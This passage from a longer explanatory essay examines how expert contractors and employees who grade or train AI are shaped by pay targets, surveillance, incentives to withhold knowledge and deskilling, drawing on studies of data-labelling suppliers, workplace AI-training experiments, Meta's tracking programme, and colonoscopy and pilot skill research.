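Mercor pays graders by the hour but also sets a target time for each task, which gives them a reason to rush. A program called Insightful records contractors' working time to the second, and the company can deduct time that the program classes as unproductive. Chris saw people mention in the group chat that they had run over on a difficult task, and the next day they were gone. He began switching Insightful off while he read instructions. If he still passed the target, he switched it off again and finished the task unpaid.

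For someone who does this, the hourly rate becomes a fixed price per task:

real hourly pay = stated rate × target time ÷ time the task really takes

A retail specialist in Dzieza's report had her target time for a task cut from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. If the task actually took eight hours, a stated rate of $50 an hour would come to about $22 an hour. She could avoid the loss only by working less carefully or getting help.

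Unpaid work also makes the supplier's records misleading. Insightful would record the task as taking three and a half hours, which makes the target look reasonable and could justify another cut. Under the ratchet effect, piece-rate workers hide how fast they can work, but Chris had reason to hide how long careful work took, because he could lose his place if Mercor found out.

Tasks can also be scarce. On Katya's second project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and everyone worked as fast as they could while a bar on the screen showed how many were left. Someone who read every answer twice would have got fewer tasks. Higher pay alone may not make workers more careful. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that online workers who earned more per task did more tasks but did them no better. Those tasks were sorting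 images and solving word puzzles, so the result may not hold for a lawyer grading a contract.

A grader who can lose work for disagreeing with a reviewer has a reason to guess what the reviewer will think. Suppose a lawyer is 90 per cent sure that a memo contains a serious error, but sees only a 30 per cent chance that the reviewer will notice it. Her verdict has a 70 per cent chance of matching the reviewer's if she passes the memo, but only 30 per cent if she fails it. She protects her income by passing a memo she believes is wrong, and the developer loses the knowledge it hired her for, even though the supplier's records still show high agreement.

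Rewarding graders for matching one another works better on easy questions than on hard ones. If three graders each independently have an 80 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 30 per cent chance of noticing a subtle error, the majority will notice it about 22 per cent of the time, less often than a single grader would. A grader who is paid to match the others will learn not to mention such errors.

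Rewards of this kind can still help. In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (2011), Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen compared several ways of motivating online workers to analyse content. The workers were most accurate when their pay depended on thinking about how their peers would answer. This result may not apply to experts, who are valuable partly because they see what most people miss.

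It is less clear how often suppliers punish disagreement. The workers in Dzieza's report mostly describe people losing their place because they were slow. Chris's colleagues who asked for guidance might get a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes with the words "Use your judgment", but Chris believed a wrong judgement could get them fired. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that people who rated Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic had to meet and reach a consensus when their scores differed. One rater said the more domineering person would bully the other into changing their answers.

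Pay can also distort the search for faults. Some developers want rubrics only for requests that their model fails, which contractors call "stumpers". A contractor with a master's degree in linguistics used to submit three or four such rubrics a week, but as the models improved in late 2025 he struggled to complete even one. A contractor in that position could keep earning by writing a vaguer request or a stricter rubric, so that a good answer counts as a failure. Nothing suggests that he did this, and a reviewer might catch it. The project ended, and five months later he still had no other work.

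### Contractors who use AI

The retail specialist with the shrinking target was also writing stumpers. She switched off Insightful, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to word her request so that they couldn't answer it, and then had another chatbot make the result sound more human. All the suppliers strictly forbid this, because they are selling human expertise and models can deteriorate when they train on AI-written data. Employees of these companies told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to keep AI-written work out.

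Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how many highly paid experts use AI to do this work. The closest evidence comes from ordinary online workers. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West had 44 of them summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that 33 to 46 per cent used a language model. In a later study, Veselovsky and colleagues put the share at about 30 per cent when nothing discouraged it. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder, such as by blocking copy and paste, roughly halved that share. The AI-assisted answers were good but resembled one another.

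These workers were writing summaries, usually for little money. Experts have more to lose if a supplier catches them using AI, but their tasks are longer and AI can save them more time. A grade copied from a chatbot is also harder to detect than copied text, because a one-word verdict has no writing style. Screen-recording software can't capture a chatbot on the contractor's phone.

If expert graders copy their verdicts from a chatbot, a developer may think its automated grader is better than it is. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66 per cent of the time. Suppose that in a similar test a fifth of the experts secretly submitted the automated grader's verdicts as their own. Measured agreement would rise to 0.8 × 66 + 0.2 × 100, or about 73 per cent, although the grader had not improved. The developer might then use the grader to replace more of its experts.

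### Who ends up grading

Contractors are a self-selected sample of their profession. A lawyer with a full-time job and plenty of clients has little reason to answer a recruiter, and one who thinks AI will ruin the profession may refuse on principle. Those who accept are more likely to be out of work, short of money, or enthusiastic about AI. Some will have been away from their profession long enough to lose some of their skill.

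Differences among the contractors could push grades in either direction. An AI enthusiast may overlook faults, while Lindsay, who told Dzieza "I hate gen AI", might look for them. A developer can't predict the overall bias from the contractors' circumstances alone.

Selection continues after hiring. Suppose a project starts with 50 careful graders and 50 quick ones, and the supplier removes anyone who misses the time targets. If this removes 40 per cent of the careful graders and 10 per cent of the quick ones, 30 careful and 45 quick graders remain, so the careful share falls from 50 to 40 per cent. Replacing the removed graders with quick learners would lower it further.

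Whether graders need to be typical of their profession depends on what the developer wants to learn. Finding a wrong deadline in a contract takes a competent lawyer, who needn't be typical. Strict hiring, such as GDPval's rejection of more than nine in ten applicants, can help a developer find competent graders. To learn what lawyers in general would accept from an AI, or whether they want one, a developer would also need to hear from people who turned the work down.

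### A supplier that publishes benchmarks

Mercor also ranks its customers' models. Angelo describes Mercor's AI Productivity Index (APEX), which uses tasks and rubrics that the company's contractors help create in medicine, law, consulting and investment banking. In the first results, GPT-5 scored highest, at 64.2 per cent, and Mercor judged that no model was ready to do the work unsupervised. The company has since added rankings for accounting, software and AI agents.

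Low scores are good advertising for Mercor because it sells the expertise models lack, but it also has a reason not to embarrass the developers who supply nine-tenths of its revenue. Investors have an interest in the market too, and Foody told them that nobody has yet evaluated models on some of the work in more than 800 US occupations.

A subtler problem is that the same pool of experts may write both the test and the training data. Mercor uses one expert network and one set of evaluation methods for all its customers, which Foody presents as an advantage. But a developer that buys Mercor's data may train its model to suit the people who write Mercor's rubrics, even if it never sees a test question. The translation system Shy-hunyuan-MT probably gained an advantage with automated graders in a similar way. An outside researcher could check whether Mercor's customers rank higher on APEX than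 on comparable tests by organisations that sell no training data.

### Lawsuits and privacy complaints

Contractors filed three class actions against Mercor in the six months before Dzieza's report. They allege that the company wrongly treats them as independent contractors despite its "extraordinary control" over their work. Workers have brought similar suits against Surge AI and Scale AI, and Scale was settling. One suit against Mercor alleges that a man accepted a project and then found he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts or risk losing access to the platform.

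Classifying graders as independent contractors also affects the quality of their grading. Contractors have no right to overtime, paid breaks or unemployment benefits, and Mercor's $16 hourly rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. If a supplier had to pay for every hour worked, it would gain less from setting a target that careful graders can't meet.

In Europe the dispute is about monitoring. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* accuses Scale of invasive tracking and forced biometric checks on Outlier, which has more than 900,000 freelancers. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), the French complaint alleges that one tracker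 logged cursor movements and keyboard input, and the Dutch one lists connections to trackers associated with seven companies or services, including LinkedIn and Google. Four contributors also say that Scale never answered their requests for their own data.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate". It said it discloses its practices, asks for consent, and needs the tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people correctly. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

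*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) points out a problem with the appeal to consent. Scale's August notice describes a separate tool that captures the screen about once a minute on some projects, and it gives the company's "legitimate interests", not consent, as the legal basis. Contributors may refuse the tool, but then they can't do paid work on those projects. This also affects who grades the AI, because people who object to surveillance drop out.

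Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, told Dzieza that data workers may need union-like organisations with some collective ownership of what they produce, so that companies can't play them off against one another. Such organisations would be hard to build. Glenn Danas, a lawyer whose firm is suing Mercor, notes that Uber's drivers have to be in the city where they work, but if data workers organise in one place, a company can recruit somewhere cheaper.

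## Employees who hold back knowledge from workplace AI

Unlike a contractor, who sells expertise one task at a time, an employee may give it away just by working, because an employer that records calls, messages and screens can use the records to train AI. Employees who realise this have a reason to deliberately hold back what they know about how to do the job, which is called knowledge withholding.

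Employers have a lot to gain from records of how their best employees work. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant trained on the conversations of successful workers. Productivity rose by an average of 15 per cent, and novices and less skilled workers gained the most (recounted in Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, *Expertise capture in workplace AI*, 2026). The company could now use its best workers' methods through the assistant, and those workers' lead over their colleagues had narrowed.

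### Workers who learn how employers can use their records

Danielle Li later studied how workers react when they find out. For the September 2025 draft of *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li recruited 1,039 full-time American workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to complete surveys. More than 80 per cent said they knew things about dealing with clients that their employer had never recorded.

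Cullen and colleagues showed each participant one of two short videos about AI helping with difficult customers, filing expense reports and making slides. Only one video explained that developers can train such systems on recordings of people doing these tasks. They then asked participants about five ways of sharing know-how with an employer, such as documenting their work or handing over their AI prompts. The explanation increased unwillingness to share by 35 per cent on an index that combined the answers, although only one of the five differences was statistically significant on its own. More of the informed workers also said they would work more slowly or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

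People don't always do what they say they will, so the researchers also asked about a job that all the participants shared, answering surveys. AI models can now imitate survey respondents, so a participant's answers could help automate this work. In the 2025 draft, nearly everyone agreed to let the researchers train AI on their answers, and the explanation lowered the share who agreed by only about 3 per cent.

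The effect was much larger in the March 2026 version, which put money at stake. The experiment offered its 971 participants a $10 bonus for their past survey data, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*. Of those who had seen the explanation, 41 per cent refused, compared with 25 per cent of the others. With about 485 people in each group, the 16-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 6 points either way.

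These refusals are better evidence than stated intentions because refusing cost people money. But a quarter of the participants who weren't told about AI training also refused, so telling people about it accounts for 16 of the 41 percentage points. Someone who turned down $10 might have accepted $50, and people may guard the knowledge they use in their main job more closely than their survey answers, or less closely if refusing could get them fired.

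### Why sharing today can lower pay tomorrow

Cullen and colleagues explain withholding with a model of one firm and several workers over two periods. In each period, the firm agrees on a wage with each worker, who then decides how much knowledge to use on the job. The firm can't write this knowledge into the contract because it doesn't know what the worker knows. Neither side can commit to the second period's wage in advance. Between the two periods, the firm trains an AI on records from the first period.

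The AI gives the firm something to fall back on if wage talks fail. Suppose a worker can produce θ, the AI could produce α in the same position without the worker, and the worker receives a share γ of whatever the two sides gain by reaching a deal. Then

second-period wage = γ × (θ − α)

or zero if the AI could produce at least as much as the worker. A worker who produces 100 and gets half the gain earns 50 when there is no AI. If the first period's records build an AI that could produce 40, the wage falls to 30. The worker is as productive as before and the firm hasn't replaced anyone, but the firm now has less to lose by letting the worker go.

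Withholding takes effort, such as moving conversations to unrecorded channels or writing vague documents. The two sides agree on the first period's wage before the worker decides whether to withhold. If the worker values both periods equally, they are better off hiding the knowledge whenever the effort costs less than the 20 it would save.

Workers gain less from holding back knowledge when their colleagues share freely, because one worker's silence protects very little once the others have taught the AI most of what it needs. In the model, workers therefore tend to share more when their colleagues do.

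Withholding can leave everybody worse off than if the AI didn't exist. In the extreme case, workers can hide their knowledge freely, so they use none of it in the first period. The firm loses that period's output, the workers lose their wages, and the AI learns nothing. The firm would do better to promise not to train the AI on the records, but it would have to make the promise believable, like the factory owners in Sialkot.

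Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, reach a less obvious conclusion about a worker who trains an "AI twin", a model that imitates one person's way of working. In their model, the manager can see whether a result is good but not how hard the worker tried, so the manager pays a bonus for good results. If p is the chance of a good result when the worker makes an effort alongside the AI, and q is the chance when the AI does the job alone, the smallest bonus that makes the effort worthwhile is

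bonus = cost of effort ÷ (p − q)

Suppose effort costs the worker 10, p is 0.8 and q is 0.4. The bonus is then 25, and the worker's expected gain after the cost of effort is 0.8 × 25 − 10, or 10. If training makes the AI a better partner and raises p to 0.9, the gain falls to 8. If training mostly makes the AI better by itself, with p at 0.85 and q at 0.6, the gain rises to 24 because the manager must pay a larger bonus to make the worker's effort worthwhile.

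But the manager can stop paying for the effort. If a good result is worth 100 more than a bad one, the worker's effort originally added 40 to the expected result and cost the manager 20 in expected bonuses. After the second kind of training, it adds only 25 and costs 34, so the manager would rather use the AI alone. A worker who foresees this stops training the twin before it happens. Workers who consider only how much effort the twin saves them today may train it past that point. Wu and Sundararajan find that this risk is greatest where the immediate savings are largest.

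### Who should own the records?

Cullen and colleagues asked the participants who had seen the AI-training explanation whether they supported three policies. The first would ban employers from using everyday work data to develop AI. The second would let each worker decide whether to sell their own data and at what price. Under the third, workers in the same role would decide together and split the money. The second was the most popular, with 64 per cent in favour according to the draft's chart and about 70 per cent according to its text. The other two each had about 46 per cent.

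The model suggests that the popular choice may be a bad one for workers. Suppose a firm has two workers, and either one's data is enough to build an AI worth 10 to the firm, while adding the other's doesn't improve it. Once one worker has sold, the other's data is worth nothing to the firm, so the firm can play them off against each other. If they bargain jointly, the firm can't build the AI without their agreement, so the whole 10 depends on it. With bargaining power equal to the firm's, they would get 5 between them.

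Workers can even end up worse off than with no AI if each owns their own data. The table applies the earlier numbers to three workers who each produce 100, get half of any gain and have interchangeable data. It assumes they all share all their data in the first period.

| Who controls the data | Reason to withhold? | Second-period wage if the AI could produce 40 | Second-period wage if the AI could produce 120 |
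|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may use it (ban) | No | 50 | 50 |
| The firm | Yes | 30 | 0 |
| Each worker | No | 30 | 0 |
| All workers jointly | No | 50 | 60 |

When workers own their data individually, the firm needs a deal with each worker to use that worker's data. Sharing no longer weakens the worker's own position, so the worker has no reason to withhold. But the firm can still use the other two workers' data, which is just as good, so wages fall as far as they would if the firm owned all the data. A ban protects wages but gives up the extra output of an AI that could produce 120. Joint ownership keeps that output and gives the workers half of it.

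Cullen and colleagues' proof that individual ownership harms workers applies only to three or more identical workers with interchangeable data. With two workers, the firm has an extra reason to hire the second at the start, because the second worker's data will weaken the first's position later. The second worker may be able to use this to get higher pay in the first period. If each worker's data added something unique, individual ownership would pay workers much better.

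The 2025 draft has weak evidence that people feel this competition. The researchers asked participants what they would charge for a 100-minute survey to train an AI. Those who had seen the explanation asked for about $13 more than the others. When the researchers added that they might use other people's data if the price was too high, the difference fell to $4. Both estimates are too uncertain to be conclusive.

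The model also leaves out some problems with joint ownership. It treats the workers as a single union, but an expert whose records are worth far more than a beginner's may not want to share the money equally. The firm supplies the computers and much of the information in the records, and American law generally gives it the rights to what employees produce at work. A union at one company also can't withhold much if the firm can buy similar expertise from a supplier such as Mercor. The approach has worked best where workers were already organised. In 2023 the American actors' union won a contract that bars studios from using film recordings to train AI avatars without consent.

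Any kind of worker ownership also depends on being able to find and remove a person's contribution. Ekelhart and colleagues give the example of a support worker who replaces an AI's unsuitable reply with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The company logs the correction, turns it into a model answer, uses both replies to adjust the AI, and later builds the adjustment into a new assistant. The company can easily delete the log entry if it has recorded who wrote it. But once the correction has changed the AI's internal settings, it can't be deleted separately, and current methods for removing what a model has learned are unreliable. A worker who wants the right to withdraw a contribution therefore needs that right before training starts.

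### Sharing with AI or with people

People who refuse to share their expertise with AI may dislike sharing it with anyone. Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, separated this general reluctance from reluctance to share with AI. They recruited 61 degree-holding, full-time professionals in human resources, marketing, sales or management and gave each a simulated problem from their own field. A human-resources specialist, for example, had to deal with an employee who complained about a manager but didn't want anyone to file the complaint.

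Participants wrote down what they would do and why, then answered questions from two simulated colleagues. An AI model turned these responses into a list of reusable knowledge, which participants could correct. Song and colleagues then asked half of the participants whether AI systems could reuse the material, and the other half whether human professionals could.

Of the 30 people asked about reuse by AI, 23 agreed (76.7 per cent), compared with 30 of the 31 asked about reuse by people (96.8 per cent). The difference is only just statistically significant. If one more person in the AI group had agreed, it would have missed the usual 5 per cent threshold.

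The participants' reasons are consistent with a fear of losing their jobs. Five people in the AI group mentioned replacement, compared with one in the other group, and the AI group expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them. But the most common worry in both groups was that someone would use their knowledge out of context, which has little to do with automation. Those who agreed to share with either recipient were least willing to release their conversations, often because these contained private remarks about colleagues.

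Song and colleagues also asked how seven conditions would change people's willingness to share, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant no change. All seven scored above 4 in both groups: consent for specific uses, continuing control, credit, payment, expert oversight of high-stakes uses, protection against replacement, and protection against use in performance reviews. The two that mattered more to the AI group were continuing control, meaning the ability to review, correct, restrict or withdraw a contribution (6.03, against 5.26 in the other group), and credit (6.07, against 4.97). Some participants wanted to stay anonymous, so a company may need to offer credit without publishing names.

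The experiment covered only four occupations, and the material came from an hour's simulation rather than years of work. Participants were also free to refuse, unlike many employees. Song and colleagues described the AI only in general terms, so they can't tell whether people objected to its scale, its independence or something else.

Most people shared in both experiments, 59 per cent of the informed group in the $10 offer and 77 per cent of the AI group here. Withholding does the most damage when few people have the knowledge. If ten workers know how to handle a rare exception and each independently has a 41 per cent chance of refusing to share it, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.41¹⁰, or about one in 7,500. If only one worker knows, the chance of refusal is 41 per cent.

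### Copying colleagues in China

Some companies can try to copy a worker's expertise without asking. In *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a free program, developed at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, that turns a person's chats, documents and emails into instructions for an AI agent. They designed it first for teams that lose a colleague's standards and rules of thumb when that colleague leaves.

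The program produces one file about how the person works and another about how they communicate. For a software engineer, the first might include an instruction to check a change for security problems before minor ones. Users can correct the files in plain language, for example by typing "he would not say that", and the program keeps the old version in case the correction makes things worse. By late May 2026 the project had about 18,500 stars (a kind of bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub, and its public gallery listed 215 skills. Zhou and colleagues don't test whether a skill does the job as well as the person, and they warn against treating these numbers as evidence that it does.

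In *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*, Hou (2026) reports that after an employee resigned from a gaming media company in Shandong province, his former colleagues found themselves talking to an AI model trained on his working habits and conversations. The model introduced itself as his digital avatar and told them to ask questions at any time.

Other workers resisted with software. Within a week of COLLEAGUE.SKILL going viral, according to Caixin Global (2026), someone released a tool called "anti-distillation.skill". It rewrites a worker's documents for the employer, replacing the important insights with "correct but useless nonsense", and saves the real version for the worker. Another tool, "keep-a-hand.skill", identifies the skills that are hardest to replace, such as critical judgement, so that the worker can withhold them and hand over only routine procedures.

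The first tool attracted more than four million views, but views don't show how many people used it or whether it fooled anyone. Its use would be hard to detect because a manager who checked the document would find no mistakes in it. Someone who knows the job well might notice what is missing, but the employer may want the document because few such people are left.

### Meta's recording of its staff

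Recording people as they work gives them less opportunity to edit what they hand over. The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees' computers* reports that in April 2026 Meta told its American employees it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots to train AI agents, under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that the programme coincided with a new round of layoffs, which gave employees an obvious reason to connect the two.

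Meta argued that agents that use computers "need real examples of how people actually use them" and said it would not use the data for anything else. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme. Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, reported that by June Meta had told staff they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request. Workers can use a half-hour pause to keep a private conversation out of the records, but not to hide how they do their jobs all day.

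Washenko (2026) reported in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* that Meta paused the programme on 22 June because it had let the whole company see sensitive employee data. In mid-September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) described the programme as suspended. The leak and the protests both put pressure on Meta, so the case doesn't show that protests alone can stop such a programme. It also doesn't show whether anyone worked differently while Meta was recording.

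Employees who choose not to be recorded may put themselves at a disadvantage. Ekelhart and colleagues point out that a worker who wants to keep corrections and examples away from an AI assistant may have to stop using it. If the employer expects everyone to work at the speed the assistant allows, a worker who gives it up to protect future pay will perform worse now.

### Refusing to share and grading dishonestly

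These studies measured whether people would share what they know. None asked anyone to grade AI work, so they can't show whether the same people would give an AI's memo a lower mark than it deserved. A lawyer might refuse to hand over her files and still grade honestly, because she thinks she has a right to refuse but not to lie. Another might sell his files for $10 and then grade the AI's work unfairly low.

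Refusing to share knowledge and grading dishonestly also carry different incentives. Participants who refused the $10 offer lost the money, whereas a grader can usually lower a mark and still get paid. But refusing keeps that person's data out of the AI, while one low mark among hundreds may change nothing. An employer can also see who has refused and look for the knowledge elsewhere, but can't tell which marks are dishonest.

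Writing a rubric is closer to the behaviour in these studies because it requires the expert to hand over knowledge. A banker who wanted to hold back could write that a financial model "uses reasonable assumptions", which is true of every good model and gives an automated grader almost nothing to check. A useful criterion would name the assumption that beginners get wrong. A reviewer could test for withholding by checking whether the rubric separates good work from work with a subtle, known mistake.

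Researchers could measure the effect on grades directly by showing each of Cullen and colleagues' two videos to a different group of professionals, then asking both groups to grade the same work. If the group that had learned about AI training marked only the AI's work lower, the threat of replacement would be the likely reason. If the work had known faults, the researchers could also check whether that group had become less accurate or more careful.

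## Endoscopists after AI assistance: do experts keep the skill to judge?

An honest evaluator can still miss faults, because people may lose skills they stop using. Deskilling means losing the ability to do or judge a task because a machine now does it. The best-known evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors called endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube.

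### Four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, the doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. Nobody knows how many adenomas a doctor misses, so clinics track how often the doctor finds any:

adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies that found at least one adenoma or cancer ÷ all colonoscopies

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics switched it on for some dates and off for others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done in the three months before the AI arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

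Before the endoscopists had AI, they found an adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, on the days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent). The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

### What else changed

Chance is an unlikely explanation, but other things changed at the clinics besides the AI. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on the risks of relying on AI, mentions that the clinics assigned colonoscopies at random and concludes that AI substantially reduced the doctors' abilities. But the random assignment only determined which patients had colonoscopies with AI after the clinics acquired it. It did not affect which patients came in the months before.

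This matters because the detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor:

detection rate = share of patients who have an adenoma × share of those patients in whom the doctor finds one

If 40 per cent of patients have an adenoma and the doctor finds one in 71 per cent of those patients, the detection rate is 28.4 per cent. The rate could fall to 22.4 per cent because the doctor now finds an adenoma in only 56 per cent of the patients who have one, or because only about 32 per cent of the new patients have one.

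The mix of patients changed during the study. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The records lacked the reason for the colonoscopy for more than a third of patients.

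In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the extra work may have left the doctors tired or short of time. Budzyń and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the doctors did not find significantly fewer advanced adenomas (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after), which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. However, advanced adenomas are rare and may be easier to see, so the doctors could have become worse only at finding the small ones.

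The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4, a drop that could be due to chance. The clinics that started with the highest rates fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good quarter tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

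Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, fewer than they had found unaided before it was introduced. The drop could reflect a change in patients or workload, which would have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI, or a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

If AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have changed their habits without losing any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose much skill in three months. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who get used to AI markers may spend less effort watching for growths and more on other parts of the job, such as making sure they see the whole bowel lining. In their reply, the Polish researchers call their study "hypothesis-generating". Whether doctors changed a habit or lost a skill matters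 to a developer hiring graders, because a reminder or a short warm-up might correct a habit, but a lost skill takes retraining.

### Norway, Japan and the United States

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested how endoscopists perform after AI assistance is removed. At three Norwegian clinics, 13 endoscopists did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which endoscopists found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, because this measure doesn't require a laboratory test.

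| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (adenomas) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced (growths of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (growths of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after giving up the AI. The less experienced group appeared to keep some of its improvement, mostly because three endoscopists with low rates did few colonoscopies in the last phase. The improvement almost vanished once the analysis accounted for who did each colonoscopy.

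The trial doesn't rule out a loss of skill among the experienced doctors. Within its margin of error, their final rate could be anywhere from about 23 to 31 per cent, and the bottom of that range would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish one. The doctors in Poland were still using AI on other days, whereas those in Norway had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. Or the experienced doctors in Norway may never have come to depend on the AI, since it didn't help them find more growths.

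A Japanese hospital put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms and followed its doctors from 2021 to 2023. According to *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, adenoma detection rates in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved. But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide some deskilling. The Polish result is therefore still a warning, although *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

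Unaided skill matters more for evaluating an AI than for treating patients, because a developer who hires a doctor as an evaluator needs a judgement that doesn't depend on AI. Patients may not need their doctor to have much unaided skill if the AI is always on. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent at 42 American veterans' facilities that received AI, and fell slightly at 97 that did not. The study didn't test how well the doctors who received AI performed without it, and its first author considers deskilling an open question.

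### Why better AI can leave weaker checkers

Employers may have little reason to preserve that skill. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation whose staff work alongside an automated checker that sometimes fails. The organisation decides how much to spend on keeping its staff able to find errors. The better the checker, the fewer extra errors a skilled person catches when the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice.

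In their numerical example, an organisation with a mediocre checker finds 86.8 per cent of errors while the checker works and 75.0 per cent when it first fails. An organisation with an excellent checker finds 99.3 per cent while the checker works but only 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails, because staff no longer practise. These numbers come from the model's assumptions, not from a real workplace.

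Retraining people after the failure is too slow to prevent the first errors. Suppose retraining takes four months to have any effect and staff lose 10 per cent of their skill each month. To still have enough skill in the fourth month, after three months of loss, they need to start with about 1.37 times the required amount (1 ÷ 0.9³).

Workers may not notice that they need the practice, either. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed even after weeks of using it, and people may be no better at noticing a gradual loss of skill.

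### Leaving the job and falling out of date

The colonoscopy studies tested endoscopists who were still practicing while AI helped them spot polyps. Many of the laid-off professionals who grade AI on contract no longer do their old jobs at all, so they may lose more of their skill.

Other graders may remember everything but fall behind as the job's standards change. For example, American guidelines have lowered the starting age for bowel-cancer screening to 45. A doctor who retired before that change might mark an AI down for recommending screening to a 46-year-old. This doctor needs to learn the new guideline, and more practice at colonoscopy wouldn't help. The mistake is hard to spot from the grades alone, because a grader can apply an old rule confidently and consistently.

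The evidence on forgetting is better. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined results from 457 reports on skills that people had stopped using. People lost half of the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months. Someone whose accuracy had risen from 60 to 90 per cent in training would therefore fall to 75 per cent after about half a year.

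A lawyer with 20 years' experience probably forgets more slowly, because these estimates describe gains from initial training. But the analysis covered only skills with a physical component, and a 1998 review that Gan and Gan cited found that mental skills fade faster than physical ones.

Pilots show the same difference. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. They could still handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at tasks such as remembering procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

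Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots who had kept flying but had left much of the work to automation. In a Boeing 747 simulator, most could still fly by hand, although only two said they ever practised with all the automation off. They did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer. Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning a landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and all but one made at least one of the navigation errors the researchers described.

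Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Pilots who closely follow what the automation is doing may therefore keep more of their skill, or weaker pilots may find it harder to concentrate. The researchers had not tested these pilots before they began using automation, so they couldn't measure how much skill each had lost.

Recent practice may matter more than a long career. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 study of 126 airline pilots in which recent flying was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience was. A developer that asks applicants only how many years they have worked could therefore hire graders who are out of practice.

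Some regulators require recent practice. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator who works too few shifts in a quarter must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. These rules show what regulators consider prudent, but they don't establish how quickly a banker or translator forgets. None of the studies above followed doctors returning from a career break, who would be a closer comparison.

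### Does judging outlast doing?

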